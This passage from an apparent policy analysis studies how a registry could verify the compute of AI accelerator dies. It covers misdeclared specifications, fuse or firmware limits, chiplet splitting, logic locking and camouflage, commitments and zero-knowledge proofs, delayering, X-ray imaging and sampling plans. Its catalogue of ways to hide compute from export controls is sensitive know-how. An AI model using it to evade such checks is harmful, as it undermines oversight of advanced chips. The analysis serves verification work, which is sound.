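The specification that Sophgo gave TSMC doesn't seem to be public, but it would have had to be very inaccurate to keep the die outside the current US thresholds. Analysts generally estimate that the 910C performs about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 390 trillion per die. That gives each die a TPP of 6,240 and a performance density of 9.4. A die of 665 square millimetres falls outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below about 2,130, a third of the estimated figure, and no reasonable error in the clock rate would explain a gap that large.

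Counting the arithmetic units would therefore have settled the classification. The layout should also have shown HBM interfaces, and the die's size alone was a reason to examine the design.

The 2023 warning sign for chip factories, which set a limit of 50 billion transistors, might not have applied to this die. The area formula gives 60 billion transistors for a 7-nanometre die of this size, but it usually overestimates. At the A100's actual density, the die would have only about 44 billion. Both figures exceed the limit of 30 billion in the later Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

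Software that compared each new layout with earlier ones could have raised a different suspicion. TSMC made the computing die of Huawei's original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* describes the Sophgo chip as closely resembling that processor. The software might have found blocks shared by the two designs, prompting TSMC to ask why Sophgo had them. It would have missed blocks that Huawei had redrawn, and TSMC's contracts may not have allowed the comparison.

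No design file could have shown who would receive the chips. TRT World's *The secret supply chain* reports that Sophgo's founder, Micree Zhan, also co-founded Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin miners, but that connection doesn't show whether the chips were going to Huawei. Sales records would have been more useful. An inspector could also have asked for the Sophgo products that contained these 2 million dies.

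How much the false identity mattered depends on when TSMC shipped the dies. After the October 2023 rule took effect, classifying the dies correctly would have been enough to show that the sale needed a licence, because exporting a 3A090 chip to any Chinese company required one. Before then, 3A090 covered only chips that also had fast links. If the dies failed that test, an ordinary Chinese customer could have bought them lawfully, and only Huawei's involvement would have made the sale illegal.

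### False specifications

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the risk of misrepresentation "not hypothetical" in the preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It describes persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. TSMC says in its annual report that controls often depend on features that a factory may be unable to verify for itself.

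A registry could verify most declared totals by recalculating them from the netlist. The original Ascend 910, for example, completes 131,072 steps on 16-bit numbers per cycle. A 665-square-millimetre die that did the same would have to run below 0.51 gigahertz to stay outside the US entry, and a timing check would show whether such a low clock limit was plausible.

Leaving out a mode is harder to detect than giving a false clock rate. A declared 16-bit unit that can also complete four 8-bit steps per cycle has twice the declared TPP. The reviewer should simulate the unit under every setting of its control inputs. Twelve inputs have only 4,096 settings, but a unit controlled by long instructions may have too many to try one by one.

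A different file sent to the factory would defeat the calculation, however carefully the reviewer worked.

### Units that someone could switch back on

Manufacturers disable parts of a die with fuses (tiny elements that the factory changes permanently), firmware (software stored in the device) or connections in the package. The method matters because such limits have sometimes been reversed. Around 2010, some owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card installed the firmware of a more expensive model and gained 128 more arithmetic units, an increase of 9%. In 2021 Nvidia limited its RTX 3060 to make it less attractive for mining Ethereum, but weeks later it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

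A reviewer can trace the signal that disables each unit back to its source. If the signal comes from a register that firmware can write, a firmware change can remove the limit, and the manufacturer can usually make that change even if customers can't. If the signal comes from a fuse, the reviewer still needs to look for test modes that override the fuse and check finished chips to confirm that the factory has set it.

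The number of disabled units can also reveal understated capability. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an H100 die has 0.8 defects on average, and about one die in 5,000 has six or more. Yet Nvidia disables 30 of the die's 144 processor cores in the plug-in card, so most of the disabled cores must work unless the real defect rate is much higher. Defects tend to cluster, so this calculation understates the number of dies with many defects, but not by enough to explain a whole product line.

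### One processor on several dies

A designer can divide a large processor among dies that look modest on their own. A die of 82 square millimetres with the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 1,590, too low to meet the US thresholds. Four of them in one package would have a TPP of about 6,360, which would meet them.

Most companies divide processors into several dies for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C. It suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies so that a higher share would work, because it expected to rely more on Chinese factories. The 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 8,000. Each die contributes about 4,000, below the main threshold of 4,800. But splitting a uniform design into two equal dies halves the area as well as the TPP,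 so each die still has a performance density of about 10 and meets the density test in paragraph .a.

The US density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a registry would need to look for the connection between the dies, which is usually a dense strip of contacts along one edge. The strip can be short because the first version of UCIe, an industry standard for joining dies, allows about 1,300 gigabytes per second per millimetre of edge. One millimetre could therefore carry more data than all the NVLinks on an H100.

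A die's layout shows that it can connect to another die, but not how many dies a packaging company will connect. The registry could approve such a die only for named packages, calculate the TPP of each package, and compare the number of dies that leave the factory with the number that go into approved products. Dies missing without explanation would be as serious as an undeclared package. This check would fail if the packaging company gave false figures or if dies went to a country outside the agreement.

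### Arithmetic presented as something else

Many legitimate chips use the same multiply-and-add operation as neural networks. Radar processors and mobile base stations use it, and graphics cards use it for images. A designer may therefore describe the hardware accurately and mislead the reviewer only about its use.

The reviewer can compare the hardware with what the stated task needs. Suppose a base station has 64 antennas, sends 16 streams of data at once and handles 122.88 million samples per second. To work out what each antenna should transmit, it multiplies a 64-by-16 matrix by the data for each sample. Each multiplication involves complex numbers, so it takes four ordinary steps:

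64 × 16 × 122.88 × 10⁶ × 4 ≈ 0.5 × 10¹² steps per second

At 16 bits, this requires a TPP of about 16. Other base station tasks would add to that, and the designer might want spare capacity for several radio bands. But a TPP of 1,600 would be a hundred times what this task requires, and the designer should have to explain the difference.

An estimate like this can justify questioning the designers but is not enough to classify the chip, because designers can always claim that a future product will need more arithmetic. The count should still include general-purpose units as well as matrix units, with a note of which units can run at the same time.

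Reconfigurable chips need a different calculation because their arithmetic circuits don't exist until a customer loads a configuration. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, compared circuits built from an FPGA's lookup tables with the same circuits built from standard cells. On average, the FPGA versions needed about 35 times the area, were 3.4 to 4.6 times slower and used 14 times the power. With the area and speed penalties, the 8.5 square millimetres of 16-bit units that reach a TPP of 1,600 at 5 nanometres would grow to at least 1,000 square millimetres, more than a single exposure can print.

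Kuon and Rose tested chips made on a 90-nanometre process, so these ratios are only a guide. Many FPGAs have fixed multipliers that avoid most of the penalty. The reviewer can count these multipliers directly and use the penalties to estimate an upper limit on what the rest of the chip could add.

### Locked and disguised netlists

Some designers have an honest reason to make a netlist hard to understand, because they don't trust the factory with it. Logic locking adds gates that need a secret key, which the designer loads into each chip after manufacture. A chip with the wrong key gives wrong answers, so any copies or extra chips the factory made would not work properly without the right one.

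Logic locking is not especially secure. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits by using a logic solver and the outputs of a working chip to find suitable keys. Later locking methods resist that attack, but in *GNNUnlock*, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) used a graph neural network to find and remove the protective gates without a working chip. They report success rates of 99.24% to 100% on several of the newer methods.

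These were mostly small circuits, and an accelerator's multipliers could be much harder, because multiplication is notoriously difficult for logic solvers. A registry could require the key instead. The reviewer should still examine the design with other keys, in case one activates arithmetic that the declared key leaves idle.

Counting multipliers doesn't always require the key, because a few hundred extra gates among millions leave most of the multipliers' grids of AND gates and adders recognisable. Hiding every adder would take many more gates. A textbook full adder has five gates, so adding one to each would increase its gate count by 20%, and would also reduce the clock rate if the extra gate were on the slowest path.

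Disguising the structure is a greater danger for automatic labelling. In *AttackGNN*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024) trained software to alter circuits without changing their function. They report that it fooled all five hardware-security programs they tested, which were based on graph neural networks. These included programs for reverse engineering, so a registry shouldn't clear a block just because a neural network has labelled it harmless.

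Camouflaged gates are drawn so alike that an analyst with a microscope can't tell them apart. *Security Analysis of Integrated Circuit Camouflaging* (Rajendran, Sam and colleagues, 2013) describes one that can act as any of three gate types. Compared with an ordinary NAND gate, it has about 4 times the area and 1.6 times the delay, and uses about 5.5 times the power. A designer might accept that overhead for a small secret circuit but is unlikely to for a large array. Camouflage should also work less well against a registry than against a microscope, because the factory's files have to specify the layers that make the gates different.

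The strongest protection replaces a block with reconfigurable circuits and keeps the configuration secret, so the reviewer cannot recover the block's function from the file. The block then incurs roughly the penalties that Kuon and Rose measured, so this is a poor way to hide a large amount of arithmetic.

This research mostly measures whether someone can recover a key or fool a particular program. There seems to be no published test in which a designer hid the arrays of a full-size accelerator and an independent team tried to find them.

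### How much can a designer hide?

An accelerator's arrays, memory connections and heat should be hard to hide all at once, but each is weaker evidence than it seems. The 16-bit units needed for a TPP of 1,600 can fit among the other logic in about 1% of a large modern die.

A training chip could also be useful without a wide memory interface, because much of the arithmetic in training involves large matrices. Suppose a chip calculates a square block of the answer to a large matrix multiplication, b numbers on each side. If it keeps the running sums on the die, it uses each 16-bit number it fetches b times and completes b ÷ 2 operations per byte fetched. With b at 2,000, it could perform 100 trillion operations per second with a memory bandwidth of only 100 gigabytes per second, about what a laptop has. The running sums would take up 16 megabytes at four bytes each. Ordinary memory would,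 however, make the chip much slower at producing text for a single user.

Heat is harder to avoid. The H100 uses 700 watts for 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.7 watts per trillion. At that efficiency, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs 70 watts and one with a TPP of 4,800 needs 210. That much power would be impossible to overlook in a phone, but a server processor that already uses 300 watts could contain a hidden array, especially if the array and the rest of the processor didn't run at the same time. The package drawing and the number of power contacts would give an upper limit on power, although they wouldn't show what uses it.

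The most powerful chips are therefore the hardest to disguise. A designer hiding an H100-class accelerator has to find another explanation for hundreds of watts of power draw and a large share of the die. A chip with a tenth of that performance would be easier to hide, and its designer could try to compensate by using more of them.

The ten small chips that match one H100's TPP also have to exchange data. In the simplest form of training, every chip has a copy of the model and works on different text. For a model with P weights, each chip performs about 6P operations per piece of text and sends about 4P bytes after each step. Suppose it sustains 40 trillion operations per second and can send 32 gigabytes per second. The exchange takes no longer than the arithmetic if each chip processes at least this much text per step:

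4 × 40 × 10¹² ÷ (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 830 pieces

A cluster of 5,000 chips, equal to about 500 H100s, would process about 4 million pieces per step, which is normal for a large model. A cluster of 100,000 chips would process 83 million, more than developers usually use because very large steps waste computation. A model too large for one chip's memory would require even more communication. Small chips could therefore support a substantial secret project, but they would be a poor substitute for the largest clusters.

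They would also need factory capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. A country with that capacity could make modest chips in large numbers, so the registry should record how many chips of each design the factory makes. Phone processors would dominate any simple ranking by total TPP, but a design made in large quantities with no identifiable consumer product would be more suspicious.

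### The rule for disabled and unreadable blocks

A registry should classify a die by the maximum performance of the full die, so that a false product specification or a reversible firmware limit can't lower the classification. An H20 would then count as an H100 until Nvidia proved that nobody could restore the missing performance. It seems right to put the burden of proof on Nvidia, because it knows how it disabled the units and an inspector doesn't.

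When a reviewer can't read a block well enough to count its units, the registry can mark it as unresolved and use its area to set an upper limit on how many it could contain. Counting it as zero would reward designers for hiding circuitry, but counting every unreadable block as an accelerator would penalize those who protect a small security circuit or license a block from another company.

The table uses the earlier estimates of unit size at 1.5 gigahertz. It assumes that 8-bit units can provide three times the TPP of standard 16-bit ones in the same area, since each can be one-sixth the size but has half the bit length.

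| Process | TPP per mm², 16-bit units | TPP per mm², 8-bit units | Area for a TPP of 1,600, 8-bit units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 39 | 118 | 13.6 mm² |
| 7 nm | 123 | 370 | 4.3 mm² |
| 5 nm | 188 | 563 | 2.8 mm² |

These areas could be wrong by a factor of two, so a cautious reviewer would halve the last column. Arithmetic hardware already found elsewhere on the die also counts toward the total. If a 5-nanometre die has a known TPP of 350, a completely unreadable block of 2.2 square millimetres could bring the total to 1,600. The areas of several small blocks should be added together, because a designer could otherwise stay under the limit by dividing a large block.

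If the worst case stays below the threshold, the reviewer can clear the chip without reading the block. Otherwise the factory shouldn't start volume production until someone settles the chip's classification. The designer could supply the key, show the block to inspectors at a secure site or accept the worst-case classification. The supplier of a licensed block could show it to the inspectors once, and they could match later copies against the approved drawing without giving each customer access to it.

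## Running the review and checking the finished chip

The review described so far depends on someone outside the company being allowed to read its design files. Chip companies treat these files as trade secrets, so a treaty would have to settle who can read them, where, and what the reader can take away. Inspectors would also need evidence that the factory made its chips from the files they read.

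### Why designers would resist

A layout contains several companies' secrets. The circuit belongs to the designer, the standard cells usually to the factory, and some large blocks to suppliers such as Arm or Synopsys. The designer can't consent to inspection on behalf of the others, and contracts already limit what a factory may do with a customer's files. *BlindMarket* (2026), a proposal for trading licensed blocks, describes the same conflict between companies. A buyer who wants mathematical proof that a block works must normally see the whole block before paying, and could then copy it.

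Rivals can already buy a finished chip and pay a laboratory to take it apart, so the objection is weaker for products sold publicly. But a registry would receive the design files months before the first sale, when they are most valuable to a competitor. The files would also be editable, and no laboratory can fully recover that editable form from the silicon.

The designs of chips for radar, satellites or codebreaking may be state secrets, and a government may refuse to show them to a rival on any terms. Exempting all military chips would leave a gap, so a treaty could instead let a state keep a chip's design file secret if it accepts the worst-case estimate for unreadable blocks and a limit on the number of chips. By that estimate, a secret 7-nanometre die of 100 square millimetres would have a TPP of 37,000, so a thousand of them would count as about 2,300 H100s. The estimate is far too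 high for almost any real chip, but a state might accept it for a few hundred radar processors.

Companies would probably prefer that their own government keep the files rather than an international body, but other governments would trust that government less. A third option is to leave the layouts at the factory, which already holds those of all its customers, so there would be no new copy to steal.

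### Four ways to share a design

Under **full deposit**, the designer sends the netlist, layout and package drawing to the inspecting body. Reviewers can use every method described so far, compare new designs with old ones, and recalculate everything if the treaty's definitions change. However, a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose the whole industry's designs.

**Inspection on site.** Reviewers read the files in a closed room at the designer's or factory's premises and leave with only the agreed results. They have to trust that the host's computers display the real file and run the analysis correctly. They could instead bring their own computer and leave it behind for the host to destroy, which would ease their concerns about doctored software and the host's concerns about stolen data.

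In a declared list, the designer reports block areas, the number of arithmetic units, the number formats and the external interfaces. For commercial chips, much of this is already in white papers. Without access to the design file, inspectors can check the list only against finished chips.

The designer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the file, a short code that ties the designer to the file's exact contents without revealing them. The designer then uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove particular facts about the file to the inspector while disclosing almost nothing else.

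| Arrangement | What inspectors learn | What inspectors must trust | What designers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deposit | Everything | That the deposited file is the one the factory uses | The registry's security and staff, for years |
| Inspection on site | Agreed results, and whatever reviewers remember | The same, and the host's computers unless they bring their own | The reviewers, during the visit |
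| Declared list | Areas, counts and interfaces | The designer's figures, until tests on chips confirm them | Very little |
| Cryptography | The proven facts and the approximate size of the circuit | The mathematics, and that the factory uses the committed file | The mathematics and the software |

A registry could combine these arrangements. Every designer would submit a declared list and a commitment, and the files would stay at the factory. Reviewers would visit only for designs that the coarse screen flagged. Most files would stay closed, and the commitment would stop a designer from preparing a cleaner version before the visit.

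### How a commitment and a proof work

To make a commitment, the designer adds a long random number to the file and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a code of typically 256 bits. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, and changing a single polygon gives a different code. If the designer later opens the file to reviewers, they can recompute the code and confirm it is the same file. Companies could do this today at almost no cost, but a commitment doesn't reveal what the file contains.

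Proving facts about a closed file is much harder. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, present what they call the first method for formally verifying hardware while keeping the design secret. It proves that a secret circuit does the same thing as a public one, such as a textbook multiplier:

1. The designer commits to the secret circuit.
2. Software connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a final gate that outputs 1 if their answers ever differ.
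3. It translates the combined circuit into clauses, which are short logical conditions that must all hold. A two-input AND gate needs three. One more clause claims that the final gate outputs 1.
4. The designer's computer derives a contradiction from the clauses, which means that no input can make the answers differ.
5. The inspector's computer checks every step of the derivation without seeing the clauses.

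A dishonest designer could hide a contradiction in the secret circuit's clauses, which would make the derivation succeed whatever the circuit did. The method therefore also requires proof that the secret clauses can all be true together and that they share only the inputs and outputs with the public part. The inspector still learns the number of clauses and the length of the proof, which reveal roughly how many gates the circuit has. A registry would want this information anyway, though a chip vendor might object to disclosing it.

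Shen and colleagues tested 37 circuits. These are some of the largest, together with smaller multipliers for comparison.

| Circuit | Clauses | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point multiplier | 354 | 27 seconds |
| Whole-number multiplier, 4 by 4 bits | 246 | 53 seconds |
| Whole-number multiplier, 5 by 5 bits | 436 | 7 minutes |
| Whole-number multiplier, 6 by 6 bits | 683 | 69 minutes |
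| Substitution table from the AES encryption standard | 700 | 83 minutes |
| Multiplier for the special arithmetic of cryptography, 8 by 8 bits | 538 | 166 minutes |

The circuit with the most clauses has only a few hundred gates, while a tensor core in an H100 has perhaps 250,000 to 500,000. Whole-number multipliers take eight to ten times as long with each extra bit. If the time kept rising tenfold, an 8-bit multiplier would take almost five days, and the 11-bit multiplier inside a 16-bit floating-point unit would take 13 years. A faster version of the method, which reveals a little more about the structure of the proof, is at most 2.9 times as fast.

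The result for 8-bit floating-point numbers is more encouraging, because recent accelerators use such formats heavily. The multiplier was presumably easy to prove because these numbers have only a few digits apart from the exponent. A designer could prove one such unit and then show that the others are copies.

But the registry also needs to know that nothing else on the die multiplies, which is a claim about every gate on the chip. For now, proofs of this kind are practical only for very small blocks, and nobody seems to have published one for a whole processor. Older confidential methods run test inputs through the hidden circuit instead. As Shen and colleagues point out, such tests can miss logic that responds only to rare inputs, so they could miss a number format that an undocumented setting switches on.

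### When the factory uses another file

A reviewer could correctly calculate a TPP of 300 from the registered layout, but if the factory makes its masks from a second file with a large multiplier array, that figure won't apply to the finished chip. A commitment doesn't prevent this, because it binds only the designer, not the factory, to the registered file.

Inspectors could check part of the link between the registered layout and the finished chips by running the factory's mask-preparation software on the layout and comparing the output with the files at the mask shop. But the factory might still own a second set of masks. The registered file can also be out of date for honest reasons, because designers change their chips, often by redrawing a few metal layers after the first samples fail. Only the finished chips provide direct evidence of what the factory made.

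### Removing layers under an electron microscope

An electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only at the surface, so the laboratory has to take the chip apart. As Karadağ and colleagues describe it, technicians usually dissolve a plastic package in acid, or mill off the metal lid of an advanced package. They often cut one sample in half first to see each layer's thickness and material. They then remove the layers of the other samples with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, and photograph each layer in thousands of overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles and aligns the layers.

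A mistake in polishing can't be undone, so a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip. The equipment can cost millions of dollars. But a registry's laboratory already has the layout, so it only needs to compare the images with that layout and can skip the difficult job of rebuilding a netlist from the images.

The best public test of this comparison is a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They used four chips that one of the team had designed earlier, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files. The people looking for the changes, who didn't know what or where they were, photographed the lowest layers of each chip and used software to compare every standard cell with the altered design files.

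According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the software found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres and missed three at 28, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, about one for every 3,000 cells.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their software averages many pictures of each type of cell to reduce noise, then compares the positions of the small vertical contacts. It missed none of the changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It did worse on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright flaws in the images for contacts. They also found that some cells with different functions look almost the same in these images, so a sharper microscope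 may not solve every problem.

None of these chips is close to a current accelerator, and the wider research has the same gap. Of the papers Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, only four cover FinFETs, and none covers the newer gate-all-around transistors, which factories introduced around 2022. Another 39 papers on taking chips apart don't name the manufacturing process. Commercial laboratories are evidently ahead, since TechInsights sells floor plans of Nvidia's B200, but they don't publish error rates that a treaty body could rely on.

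### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show the inside of a chip without removing its layers. The instrument records the sample from many angles, and a computer builds a three-dimensional picture, as in a hospital CT scan. No X-ray lens is sharp enough to show transistors, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in tiny steps so that the illuminated spots overlap, record how the X-rays scatter at each step, and calculate the picture from the overlapping measurements.

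*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) still has the sharpest result, showing individual transistors in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that the team used an ion beam to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, which ruined the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour.

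Even that would be far too slow for a whole accelerator. At the published rate of 14,000 picture elements per second, each 4 nanometres wide, a 40-hour scan covers about 130 cubic micrometres. If the circuitry of an H100 die is 10 micrometres deep, its volume is about 8 billion cubic micrometres, and scanning it would take almost 300,000 years, or about 7,000 years with the upgraded source.

Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues published the newest result in *BeST* in November 2026. They scanned part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, which had been thinned from the back, at a synchrotron in Hamburg. Their reconstruction covers about 42 by 42 micrometres and is 6 micrometres deep, with 4,800 by 4,800 by 700 elements of 8.8 nanometres each. The edges of selected wires are sharp to about 23 nanometres, but the resolution may be worse elsewhere. The main advance is in the software, which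 took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200 to recover the wiring from data on which the usual two-step method had failed.

A registry could hardly send every sample to a synchrotron, which is a large particle accelerator. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) built their instrument at a US government laboratory from a modified electron microscope, as they describe in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. They scanned a 130-nanometre chip, thinned to six layers of circuitry, and estimate that two hours would have been enough for a similar image.

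| Work | Chip | Resolution | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidukas and colleagues | 7 nm | 4 nm | Less than 5 µm across | 40 hours to collect data |
| Gruen and colleagues | 40 nm | About 23 nm at selected edges | 42 × 42 × 6 µm | 35 hours to reconstruct |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 130 nm | 75–80 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | Just over 10 hours to collect data |

Some methods don't need such a small sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute also describes earlier work on a 16-nanometre FinFET chip, which reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres with a flat sample and could zoom in on chosen parts. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) lists imaging fully intact dies as an advantage of X-rays over electron microscopes. This could suit a registry that wants a close look at a few places on a chip. The region that Gruen's team scanned would hold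 about seven of the 16-bit arithmetic units in a 5-nanometre accelerator, by the earlier estimate of their size, but a resolution of 23 nanometres is too coarse to read their gates.

### Running a benchmark

The cheapest test leaves the chip in its package and gives it a large matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with n numbers on each side takes 2n³ operations, so if the chip finishes in t seconds:

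TPP achieved = 2 × n³ × bit length ÷ (t × 10¹²)

Multiplying two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 8.8 trillion operations. A chip that finishes in 12 milliseconds has achieved 733 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 733 by the 16-bit width gives a TPP of at least about 11,700. This is a minimum because real programs never quite reach the chip's peak rate.

A benchmark can therefore expose a chip that is faster than its registered file allows. If reviewers calculated a full-die maximum of 1,200 and the chip achieves 3,000, either they made a mistake or the factory used another file. A slow result proves much less, because the designer normally writes the software that runs the chip, and that software could leave units idle or lower the clock rate during the test. Benchmarking an H20 would likewise not reveal that its die is an H100's.

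Inspectors should write their own test programs where they can, try every number format, and record the power the chip draws. A test takes minutes and does no damage, so they can test hundreds of chips.

### Why a registry can work with coarser images

Puschner's team looked for changes to single cells because a few gates can be enough for a backdoor. By the earlier estimate, an H100 has roughly 4 billion gates and storage elements. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a cell-by-cell comparison of its die would produce about 1.3 million false alarms, far too many for people to check.

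A hidden multiplier array would still stand out. At 5 nanometres, an array of 16-bit units with a TPP of 1,600 covers about 8.5 square millimetres and has at least 16 million gates. If false alarms were spread evenly over the die, about 14,000 would fall in that area. If the registered drawing shows something else there, most of the array's gates won't match it. Even if the software missed half of these mismatches, the array would be obvious.

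Coarser images are also much faster to take, because doubling the width of the pixels cuts their number to a quarter. Photographing one layer of an H100 die with 5-nanometre pixels requires about 33 trillion of them, which would take 38 days at an assumed 10 million pixels per second. With 100-nanometre pixels, it would take just over two hours at the same speed.

The main blocks are much larger than that. One of the H100's tensor cores should be about 360 micrometres on each side, and a single 16-bit unit about 16 micrometres. Commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to Fonseca and colleagues, which is fine enough in principle to measure the blocks and count the copies. Enthusiasts have already photographed the cores of Nvidia's graphics cards in infrared through the back of the die. Nobody seems to have tested either method on accelerators with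 deliberately altered layouts, so a registry would need to run that trial first.

Coarse images can't show what each multiplier does. A designer could register a unit that completes one 8-bit product per cycle and build one of nearly the same size that completes two. To catch this, the laboratory can photograph a few randomly chosen units at full resolution and compare them with the layout cell by cell. If the designer altered a share r of the units and the laboratory examines k of them, the chance of picking at least one altered unit is:

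1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If the designer doubled the output of half the units, the TPP would rise by 50%, and a random sample of ten units would have a 99.9% chance of including an altered one. If the designer altered only a tenth of the units, the laboratory would need to sample 29 for a 95% chance of including one, but the TPP would rise by just 10%.

### A sampling plan

Taking chips apart destroys them, so inspectors have to judge a whole production run from a sample. The following plan uses cheap tests on many chips and expensive ones on a few.

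1. The factory declares every wafer it processes for a registered design, and inspectors reconcile the number of wafers with the number of dies and packages.
2. After the chips are finished, inspectors choose serial numbers at random. They take at least one chip from each production lot, which is normally 25 wafers that go through the factory together.
3. They run the benchmark on every chosen chip, measure its power, and take a coarse image of the die.
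4. They pick some of these chips at random, remove the layers, and compare the whole die with the registered layout at low resolution and a few units at high resolution.
5. If a chip doesn't match, they repeat the test on another chip from the same wafer, in case the laboratory damaged the first.

The chance of catching a substitution follows the same formula as for units on a die. If a share q of the chips came from another file, inspectors test n chips, and the test recognises an altered chip with probability s, then:

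chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s × q)ⁿ

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 chips of a registered design in a year and secretly makes 5,000 of them (5%) from a file with a much larger array. With a perfect test, inspectors who check 59 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one altered chip. If the test recognises only 90% of altered chips, they need to check 66 for the same chance.

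| Share of altered chips | 10 chips tested | 59 chips tested | 300 chips tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

A laboratory can realistically take apart ten chips each quarter. That gives only a 40% chance of catching the 5% substitution in one quarter, but 87% over a year if the factory keeps doing it. Sampling by lot improves the odds further. A wafer holds about 63 dies of 814 square millimetres, so if 50 of them work, 100,000 chips need 2,000 wafers, or 80 lots. A factory that changed the masks for whole lots would alter four of the 80, and a sample of one chip from each lot would be certain to include altered chips.

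Random sampling fails for products made in very large numbers. Suppose a company makes 100 million phone processors a year and hides 5,000 accelerators among them. Only 0.005% of the chips would be accelerators, so inspectors would have to test about 60,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. Inspecting wafers would work better. A wafer holds about 60 H100-sized dies or about 600 phone processors, and an inspector could see the difference at a glance.

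A careful cheat would make the hidden accelerator the same size as the phone processor. At the H100's performance density, a die of 104 square millimetres has a TPP of about 2,000. 5,000 such dies would fit on roughly ten wafers and have the same total TPP as about 640 H100s. Factories already photograph wafers to look for defects. Inspectors could require one such image of every wafer and use software to compare the blocks it shows with the registered layout, provided they control the camera.

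Sampling declared chips can't reveal chips the factory never declared. A factory could secretly process extra wafers and ship them separately, and every chip in the inspectors' sample would still match its file. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the number of blank wafers the factory buys with the number it declares, and monitor how long its lithography machines run.
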